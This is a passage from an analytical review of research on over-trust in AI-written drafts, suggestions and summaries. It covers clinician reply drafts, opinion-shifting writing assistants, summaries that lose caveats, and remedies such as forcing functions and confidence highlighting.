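The estimate also assumes that clinicians would edit the draft until it matched the reply they would have written alone. A clinician anchored on the draft would stop earlier, once every remaining sentence seemed acceptable. The score is therefore better evidence of how far a draft is from a clinician's own reply than of how much work the clinician would do. If the draft and the clinician's own reply differ this much, accepting the draft could change much of what the patient reads.

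### How low use and poor checking can both be true

Clinicians who ignore four drafts out of five may still trust the ones they use too much, because deciding whether to use a draft is different from deciding whether it is correct. A clinician can reject a draft at a glance because it is too long or because the message needs no reply. In the New York logs, staff preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative, and physicians preferred a more neutral tone than support staff did. None of these preferences would have led staff to reject the draft about stomach viruses, which could have been short, readable and informative.

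The New York study measured how often clinicians used drafts, while Biro and colleagues measured how often they missed errors in them. Suppose clinicians write 1,000 replies with a draft available for each, and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error. If they use 19.4% of the drafts, and are as likely to use a faulty one as a sound one, they will start from about ten faulty drafts. If they miss two-thirds of the errors, six or seven faulty replies will reach patients, compared with about 33 if they had used every draft. Low use reduces the number of errors that get through, but it doesn't make clinicians better at checking the drafts they do use.

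Clinicians may do better than this if the drafts they reject tend to be the faulty ones. The New York logs can't show whether this is so, because they record whether staff started from a draft but not whether the draft was correct.

Low use of drafts is also weak evidence of distrust. It is equally consistent with people saving effort, since a draft that needs heavy editing isn't worth opening. A clinician who reads a draft before starting an empty reply may still take an idea from it, even though the draft is logged as unused.

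### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Experiments on shorter suggestions show that suggested text can influence people who don't use it, and that it can change what writers believe. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

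*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, that found the same effect on other topics. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one typed "In my view", the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who did not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The views of people who hadn't accepted any of its suggestions also shifted.

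Half a point on this scale equals 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Gallegos and colleagues found a slightly smaller average rise, 9.74 points, after people only read an AI-written policy message. The subjects and comparisons were different, so this doesn't show that writing with AI persuades people more than reading its arguments. However, an earlier abstract of the later experiments, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, says that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence.

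Roughly three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that people's attitudes still shifted when the team warned them, before or after writing, that the AI was biased.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues investigated how this happens. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant that favoured one side, then interviewed them while replaying the writing session on screen. Suggestions appeared whenever someone paused for a couple of seconds, which was often when they were thinking about what to write next. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

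Most participants then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The essay ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment, which the participant had not intended to discuss. The participant had checked each sentence, but these checks didn't reveal that the planned benefits were missing. Participants who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a counterargument, so the AI still influenced what they wrote about.

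Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, and this may have made them less careful. One participant drifted away from a neutral position and was comfortable with that because they had always assumed they could take a sentence back. Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and began accepting later ones without reading to the end.

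Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The median person with an assistant took 28 of their 112 words from it and finished in 213 seconds, compared with 237 seconds for the median person without one. The assistant supplied a quarter of the text but saved only about a tenth of the time, partly because people had to read its suggestions.

People who saw a suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about that topic. Four times the odds would turn a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness into a 50% chance. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association probably arises because the assistant continues whatever a person has already written, so someone who mentions loneliness will get more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is stronger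 evidence because the researchers controlled which side the assistant took. People with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with a positive one wrote more about global connections.

These experiments don't show over-reliance in the strict sense, because there is no agreed right answer on the death penalty. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and an ordinary assistant may have less influence. But it is hard to attribute the interview findings to people not thinking, because most participants read the suggestions, judged them and often rewrote them. They checked whether they could agree with a sentence, but they also needed to ask what they would have written without it.

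### Knowing how the assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people supervise a writing assistant better when they understand how it works. The 48 participants knew little about such tools. All of them watched a video on how to use the assistant, and for half of them the video also explained how a language model generates suggestions and how the system filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five.

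The people with the fuller explanation made more language errors per word in their letters, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite on both measures. The two groups didn't differ clearly in how often they asked for suggestions or how much they edited them, and the researchers rated their letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

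Everyone noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so a belief that it was always right can't explain the errors that remained. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people overconfident in it, and that this group may have paid more attention to the content of suggestions than to their grammar. Hearing about a filter may also have led people to think the system had already removed the worst suggestions.

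The result is too uncertain to show that explanations are harmful. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Of the suggestions people accepted, 11% were faulty among those who had the fuller explanation and 22% among the others. The analysis of accepted suggestions in the main experiment was exploratory. The fuller video lasted almost nine minutes and the other four, so some people who watched the fuller one may have been more tired or bored when they began to write. Only 42% of them were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this language difference explained the accepted errors, but such a small experiment could easily miss an effect.

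The experiment is better evidence against the assumption that technical knowledge makes people careful. The fuller video taught people where suggestions come from, but they can know that without knowing which suggestion is wrong. Skitka's more successful training session covered the mistakes people make with automation, and even that did not reduce omission errors.

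## What over-trust does to the quality of communication

AI can make a message both kinder and less accurate, so asking whether it improves communication in general makes little sense. Researchers measure at least five qualities. A message is accurate if its claims are true, and complete if it contains what the recipient needs. The third quality is whether readers correctly understand the sender's opinion and how firmly the sender holds it. The fourth is warmth, which is usually measured by readers' ratings. The fifth is how much work the message leaves for the recipient, such as reading it, checking it and asking for missing information.

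Over-trust can harm all five, but some flaws in AI text would remain however carefully people checked it. Suppose 90% of the claims in a person's own replies are correct, compared with 85% in AI drafts and 97% in AI drafts the person has checked properly. Someone who sends the drafts unread is five points less accurate than they would be alone. That loss comes from skipping the check rather than from using AI, since checking would have made the drafts twelve points more accurate, which is seven points better than the person's own replies. Few studies include all three kinds of message, so we usually have to infer one of these effects by comparing the other two.

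### Warmer and clearer replies

The clearest benefit of AI-written messages is their warmth. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, most of which compared AI-written replies to patients with physicians' replies. In the four studies with comparable ratings of empathy, the AI replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). With that difference, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen physician's reply about 76% of the time.

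The studies behind the average had very different results. In one, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. In another, on inflammatory bowel disease, the scores were 3.98 and 3.95. In a third, with 1,133 multiple sclerosis patients, the difference was 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50.

In a 2023 study of an online forum, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. This result depends heavily on the physicians' replies, which averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. A doctor answering a stranger on a forum has little reason to write more, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how doctors write to their own patients.

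A study of pathology reports gives better evidence of a practical benefit, because it tested what patients understood. Patients scored an average of 7.98 out of 10 for comprehension with reports that GPT-4 had simplified, compared with 5.23 with the standard reports, and the time needed to explain the results fell from 35 minutes to 10.

None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and most asked people to rate AI text that no clinician had edited, so the extra warmth came from the AI's wording and didn't depend on a check. In the study with 64 patients, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but patients rated those answers highly too. The physicians found a larger number of harmful suggestions in the human experts' answers. A good check could still have removed the harmful advice from ChatGPT's answers and kept the warmth, if clinicians caught more errors in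 drafts than they did in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox.

Readers may also overestimate how much AI improves clarity. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred AI-edited research abstracts over those written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. But the preference came mainly from people who knew how each abstract had been written. Those who had to guess showed no significant preference.

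Suggested replies are short answers that an email or messaging program offers for a person to click. They already made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail in 2017, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, a 2023 paper by Hohenstein and colleagues. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, summarises their experiments with pairs of people who exchanged text messages. Suggested replies made the exchanges faster and more positive in tone, and under some conditions people saw their partners as more cooperative. However, people sometimes thought less of a partner they suspected of using the suggestions.

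The suggestions also affected the words people typed themselves. Even after excluding the AI-written text from the analysis, the researchers found that negative suggestions made conversations more negative. A person who checks each suggestion before clicking on it could still pick up its tone.

### A different picture of the writer

Readers use a message to judge its sender, and AI help changes that judgment even when the sender has read and approved the text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to respond to three political proposals each by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could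 edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI might be involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

*Average differences on scales from 0 to 100, from Röttger and colleagues. The AI paragraphs include the writers' edits.*

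AI help also multiplied by 5.3 the odds that readers would place the writer in a higher education category. If 30% of readers would have thought a writer had a degree without AI help, about 69% would think so with it.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience can't explain the preference. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

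Some of these differences may not be distortions. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion by comparing readers' impressions of the writer's own text and the AI's version, but the writer's own text may also give a false impression. Someone with firm opinions and a hesitant style may seem less sure than they are. Among writers whose own paragraphs seemed especially unconfident, AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. Some of the hesitant writers may have been unsure, in which case the AI's version was misleading, but for others it may have conveyed their views more accurately than their own text did.

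Writers approved text in which AI had made their writing clearer and made their political opinions seem more extreme, although they objected to the second change in principle. On a scale of acceptability from 0 to 100, they rated AI making their writing clearer at 80.8 on average, and AI making their opinions seem more extreme at 35.0.

A failure to check explains only part of this. These writers had their own version to compare with the AI's, which the researchers had told them to edit. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about how AI changes a writer's image made no reliable difference to how often people edited. An average shift of 4.5 points would be hard for anyone to notice in a single paragraph, but the researchers could detect it because they had thousands of paragraphs.

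Writers could reduce the problem by giving the AI more information. The 20 impressions, each rated from 0 to 100, changed by an average of 10.5 points when the AI had only the writer's numerical rating, and by 4.8 points when it was given the full paragraph and told to rewrite it. The researchers also tried to stop the AI from making opinions seem more extreme. Telling it to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. Generating several versions and automatically choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the shift toward more extreme opinions from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. Writers had liked seeming confident and clear, and the chosen versions made them seem less so.

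Two further experiments tested whether any of this affects readers. In one, 802 people each had 20 pence and could give some of it to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-written. The same people were behind both kinds of paragraph, so the AI's wording led readers to over-trust the author without giving them a good reason to expect more money back. In the other experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

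The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the distortion causes both effects. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the AI text in those cases was also competing with worse human writing. A good human editor might have produced a similar gain.

AI can also push opinions towards the middle. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. Heavy users also complained more often that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice.

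This seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes people look more extreme, but the writers in that study had to state a position before the AI wrote anything. People who ask a chatbot for an essay on a question may get a balanced one by default. Heavy users also chose to rely on the chatbot, some perhaps because they had no strong opinion. In either case, readers would learn less about what the sender thinks.

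Even light AI editing can change an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues gave AI models 86 student essays from 2021, together with an expert's feedback, and asked for several kinds of revision. One student had concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison to "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and left out "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows. A student who reread the sentence could have caught the reversal, though not a small rise in apparent confidence. But someone who has asked only for a grammar check has little reason to reread the argument.

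### Summaries that change the framing

Framing is how someone presents information, and it can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. A treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients sounds better than one that lets 400 die. An AI summary can change the framing of a message by emphasising some parts over others. A reviewer might call a headset comfortable but complain at length that its microphone broke. A summary that mentions "a comfortable headset with some durability concerns" contains no false statement, but it would give most readers a better opinion of the headset than the reviewer had.

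In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had an AI model classify texts and their AI-generated summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average across all models. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed, but the figure also includes news interviews. According to figures the researchers gave their peer reviewers, the average was about 22% for product reviews and 30% for interviews.

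Some of these changes may be labelling errors. The classifying model agreed with reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a text and its summary were independent, about 15% of pairs with no real change would still get different labels. The true figure is probably lower, because a text that is hard to classify often has a summary that is also hard to classify. The researchers also had no human summaries for comparison, which they acknowledged when a peer reviewer raised the point.

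The researchers then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headlamps and radios. People who read AI summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. UC San Diego describes customers as "32% more likely to buy" after reading the summaries, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The price people were willing to pay rose by 4.5%.

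The researchers had picked summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Their result shows that such a change can matter a great deal, but it isn't the typical effect of a summary. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, breaks the changes down by direction. With each of the four models it tested, only about 4% of summaries made a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average rise across all reviews would be about 1.3 points. The most common change, in 6% to 21% of summaries, was from positive to neutral, which would probably discourage buyers.

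The models were also small or old, GPT-3.5 among them, so the rates may be out of date, but the effect on readers doesn't depend on how often a model makes the change. Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't have helped, because nothing in it shows how negative the original was. To find that out, a reader has to open the review, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

The headset example also shows why the experiment isn't purely about framing. A summary that omits a broken microphone removes a fact as well as changing the tone, and the researchers' labels can't distinguish the two effects. The missing fact is worse for someone deciding whether to buy, because careful wording can't replace it.

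### What repeated summarising removes

Messages now often pass through more than one AI, as when a sender has an assistant write an email and the recipient has another assistant summarise it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an exaggerated version of this process. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with instructions to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instructions, and continued for 100 steps. A final step rewrote the text for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

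One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. It contained 26 trackable details. After 100 steps, roughly 50 words and about nine of the details remained. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. The city's name always stayed in and sums of money usually did, but half of the hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared after one step.

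An instruction to share the important parts means leaving things out, so losing details isn't in itself a malfunction. People also drop details and qualifications when they retell a story, and there was no human chain for comparison. It matters which details are lost, because a reader who gets the price without the warning is worse informed than one would expect from the word count.

The chains sometimes made claims sound less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used ten texts on artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absurdly sure, with assertiveness scores between 2.4 and 7.2 out of 10. By the end, all of them scored around 4.4, so the tentative texts had become more assertive and the overconfident ones less so. This would improve a message that overstates its evidence but damage one whose doubts are justified. In both cases, readers lose a clue to how strong the evidence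 is.

For each type of text, about 200 people read either the originals or the versions from the end of the chain. Those who read the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the final version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who objected. The answer was usually no longer in the text, so this doesn't mean they read carelessly. They also rated the information as less sufficient, so many of them noticed that something was missing.

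People trusted the sweetener texts more in the versions from the end of the chain. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara see a risk that readers mistake polish for reliability. That is plausible for the hedged text, but the assertive original presented its claims as beyond dispute, and readers were right to prefer a more moderate version.

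Texts seemed less balanced and less warm after the chain. Agreement that a text about a controversial campus speaker was fair to both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Personal posts about changing jobs seemed less genuine, with the rating for one post falling from 5.25 to 3.72. So AI can make a physician's brief reply seem warmer but still make a personal message seem less genuine.

Hardly any real message passes through 100 AI systems, so the losses that occur in a single step are the most relevant. Results from one model may also not hold for others. After 100 steps between AIs, 96% of the versions of an anxious post about a new job still came across mainly as anxious. After the single step that rewrote them for a human reader, 27% did, and over half had become hopeful. A friend who received a hopeful version might not realise that the writer needed reassurance.

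### Work passed to the recipient

An unchecked AI-generated message can save the sender time but take up more of the recipient's. The best-known evidence is a 2025 survey of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but has little substance. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% of the 1,150 full-time American employees surveyed said they had received workslop in the past month, and that they spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

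BetterUp, which ran the survey with researchers at Stanford, sells coaching to employers and so has an interest in finding problems at work. The numbers also rest on employees' own estimates of their time. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) calls the larger total "back-of-the-envelope math". That total seems to apply the $186 only to the four in ten employees who receive such work, which would make the average across all employees about $75 a month.

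Recipients also had to judge whether AI was to blame, and people are poor at recognising AI text, so some of what they reported may have been ordinary bad work done without AI. Senders' reports about themselves are harder to dismiss. Of those who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful or of low effort or quality.

In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI shifting work to the recipient. Some had to verify claims, and others had to dig the point out of a long document. One complained that sending polished drafts nobody had verified "moves the work of catching errors onto me". These complaints show how the problem arises, but they don't measure how much time recipients lose.

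The harm from an unchecked message grows with the number of recipients. If a sender skips a five-minute check on a memo to ten people, and each of them spends three minutes working out whether a figure is right, the group loses 30 minutes to save the sender five. The sender is usually the best person to check, since they know what they meant. If all ten recipients trust the memo, nobody loses any time at first, but any error goes uncorrected.

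A warning doesn't solve this. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who sent unreviewed AI text with a note asking the recipient to verify it. The note is honest and may prevent over-trust, but the recipient still has to do the checking, often with less information than the sender had.

Office workers can change AI text without correcting it, like the doctors who edited faulty drafts and left the errors in. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how people use AI to manage appearances at work, describes someone who edited AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues and added a grammatical error so that the reports wouldn't look too perfect. A company that measured human oversight by counting edits would have treated that deliberate error as evidence of oversight.

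The same study describes how AI meeting notes can make their own errors harder to catch. When people expect notes, fewer attend, so fewer can point out mistakes in the notes. One interviewee pointed out that the AI can miss tasks assigned during the meeting. Someone who wasn't there has no reason to suspect a task is missing from the list.

### How a caveat disappears

Suppose the manager of a library renovation has to tell the finance director what it will cost. The manager has an AI write the email and sends it without reading it. The director has another AI summarise the day's emails and doesn't open the original.

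| Stage | Text | The caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's note to the AI | "It's $4.7 million, but nobody has inspected the roof, so it could easily go up." | Complete |
| AI draft, sent unread | "The renovation budget is $4.7 million. As the roof inspection is outstanding, some adjustment may be required." | Weaker, with no direction |
| AI summary of the email | "Library renovation: $4.7 million budget, roof inspection outstanding." | Only the inspection remains |
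| Director's report to the council | "The renovation will cost $4.7 million." | Gone |

*An invented example.*

Neither AI invented anything, but the draft described a likely increase as a possible adjustment, which could mean a saving. The summary mentioned the inspection but left out its connection to the price, so the director had no reason to think the inspection mattered. When the bill arrives, the manager can cite the email in their defense, and the director can cite the summary.

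The two missing checks would have caught different omissions. If the director had opened the email, they would have seen that the price might change, but not that the manager expected it to rise. Only the manager, by reading the draft, could have noticed that it left this out. But even a careful manager could not guarantee that the director's AI would keep the warning.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a draft loses an important caveat 20% of the time and a summary loses it 50% of the time, which is about how often hedges vanished in one step of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. With no checks, 40% of caveats reach the reader. If only the sender checks, by reading every draft and restoring missing caveats, 50% do. If only the reader checks, by opening every email rather than relying on the summary, 80% do. If both check, all of them do. The reader's check helps more in this example, but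 the sender's would help more if drafts lost more caveats than summaries.

The manager could also make the caveat harder to remove by writing that the renovation will cost between $4.7 million and $5.5 million, depending on the roof. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that sums of money survived their chains much better than hedges did, though they didn't test ranges. A summary could still drop the higher figure, but a reader who saw both would know the price wasn't settled.

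## What makes readers check, and which view that supports

A remedy that works can show what the problem was. If people have stopped thinking, making them think before they see the AI's answer should help. If the wording misleads them, presenting the same answer differently should help. If they are saving effort, they should check more when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences. And if they already trust AI too little, anything that makes them warier will lead them to reject good advice.

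Any remedy for over-trust could also make people reject right answers, since ignoring an AI altogether avoids all of its mistakes. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Payment combined with feedback did this for Shaw and Nave's participants, whereas AI labels have mostly lowered belief in true and false messages alike. Liao and Sundar's verification tool reduced trust in false health claims, but their study included no true claims for comparison.

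### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a program that people can't get past without thinking. Doctors used similar steps before AI, such as naming an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, or started without some of the information. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, reports that for one-off decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

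The main drawback of cognitive forcing functions is that they irritate people. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people also followed a chatbot's wrong answers most in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so forcing functions may be least effective for the people most likely to over-trust AI. *Who Does What?* (2026), on the roles that people give AI in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

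The view that people stop checking predicts that deciding before seeing the AI's answer will help, and sometimes it does. But a person who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets already had an answer when the AI contradicted them, and they usually kept it whether the AI was right or wrong. Deciding first may therefore protect people largely by making them reluctant to change their answers.

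Not everyone who answers before consulting an AI sticks to their answer. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank the possible diagnoses for a patient before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Because every student ranked the diagnoses before using the chatbot, the exercise can't show how many more would have gone wrong without that step.

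One comparison tests the first view against the view that people save effort. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people saw an AI's full solution, part of it, or only its answer. A partial solution makes people work out the rest themselves, while a full one is easier to check. The partial solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but the full one reduced it more, so in that task, at least, making the check easier helped more than making people think harder.

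### Questions about a finished draft

Deciding before seeing the AI's output is impractical when AI drafts a message, because the person would have to write their own version and lose the time the draft was meant to save. Ghosh and colleagues tested a quicker step, in which people answered questions about the AI's work after seeing it.

The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing almost a thousand words of reviews of a productivity app. For each task, an AI showed them a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers had put a mistake into the plan and carried it into the draft. One plan contained an unsuitable step, another left out an essential step, and the third added irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, and rated it again.

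One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed about the project. Another had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues found that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions seemed ineffective or even harmful. Participants, however, considered the what-if question more helpful.

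The content of the question evidently matters too. If people only needed a push to start thinking again, both questions should have worked, and asking two should have worked at least as well as asking one. A question about assumptions directs attention to what the draft leaves out. The doctors reviewing AI replies needed that when a draft contained nothing false but failed to ask about pregnancy. This is only a possible explanation, because Ghosh and colleagues didn't design the experiment to compare different kinds of mistake.

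It is also hard to tell how much the questions hindered people when the draft was good, because only two of the five tasks contained no mistake, and one of those was a short warm-up about a library notice. A question that made people suspicious of everything would have looked successful on the other three.

### Colour-coding doubtful figures

Steyvers and colleagues found that AI models contain useful information about which of their answers are doubtful, but their answers don't include it. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of showing it.

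In the first experiment, 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using either a search engine or an AI. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. People with the AI took about half as long and did equally well on the first four choices. On the fifth, the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space for the Toyota 4Runner, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. None of the people who got a wrong answer from the AI asked it again.

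In the second experiment, 120 people made three such choices, all with an AI based on GPT-3. About a third saw plain text. For the others, the program coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Some of them also saw the more probable measurements in green. The AI was reliable on the first two choices and prone to error on the third.

On the third choice, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The difference came mostly from people who noticed a red figure and asked again. Among people with highlighting who began by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 followed up on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 on the third. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either.

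So the highlighting made people more selective about checking. They checked much more when they needed to, and only slightly more when they didn't. The drawback was the time needed for another question. People who saw the highlighting also rated the experience slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view that people stop thinking once they have an answer. Spatharioti and colleagues paid a flat fee with no bonus for accuracy, so people had little to gain from a second question, but about half asked one when a figure was red. The result fits the effort view better, because people checked when they had a reason to expect a mistake and the check was quick. It also gives some support to the wording view, because plain text makes every figure look equally certain, and people acted differently when color removed that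 impression.

The experiment's design favored highlighting, however. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair of cars, so red marks tended to coincide with real mistakes, and asking again produced the right figures. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence. The improvement also looks less impressive because highlighting mainly stopped the AI from making people do worse than chance, which would have picked the right car half the time.

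Which parts are highlighted may also matter. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI-written code, in which highlighting the parts a programmer would probably need to edit worked better than highlighting the parts where the model's confidence was lowest.

### Showing how much of a text has sources

Zhang and colleagues, who found that readers could not tell false summaries about silk and matcha from true ones, also tested a panel beside the text. The panel showed how many claims had support, for example "5/5", and named some of the sources. Each of the 81 participants rated one summary with the panel, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with neither.

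| What people saw | False summaries | True summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel showing sources | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

*Average ratings from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), from Zhang and colleagues.*

The middle row is odd, because readers can't tell whether a text is true from a label that says only that AI wrote it. The topics probably explain the result. With the label, the true summaries were about silk and matcha and the false one was about quantum computing. With text only, the topics were reversed. If people found quantum computing harder to believe, averaging the two differences cancels out that effect and leaves true summaries ahead by about 0.6 points. The panel's difference of 4.15 is far too large for the topics to explain.

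The panel raised belief in true summaries as well as lowering belief in false ones, so it did more than make people suspicious. But it was right every time because the researchers had decided in advance what it would show. They also built a program to calculate such a score automatically and tested it on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another AI model judged false. Given one true and one false answer, the program would score the true one higher only about 53.5% of the time. Counting sources alone did slightly worse than chance, since popular misconceptions have plenty of sources too. The most accurate part of the program, which checked whether five answers to the same question contradicted each other, reached only 60%. The whole procedure took 17 to 26 seconds per answer.

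Someone who believes the text because the panel shows "5/5" has not checked it, but has relied on one automated output in place of another. If the panel had been wrong, these readers would probably have followed it, and Zhang and colleagues warn of people "scanning for the green bar" instead of reading. The result fits the wording view's claim that people judge by polish when they have nothing better, because they readily judged by something else when it was available. It also fits the effort view, since looking at the panel takes almost no effort.

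### Explanations and false trust

An explanation could reduce over-trust by giving the reader something to check, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Palod and colleagues' results are less clear than their introduction, which says that one-sided explanations and the AI's own reasoning significantly increased false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong). False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. People who read an explanation arguing for the answer did accept more of the wrong answers than people who saw no explanation (58.0% compared with 54.2%), but the difference is small and each group had only 25 people. They also accepted more of the right answers, by a wider margin (74.0% compared with 60.4%).

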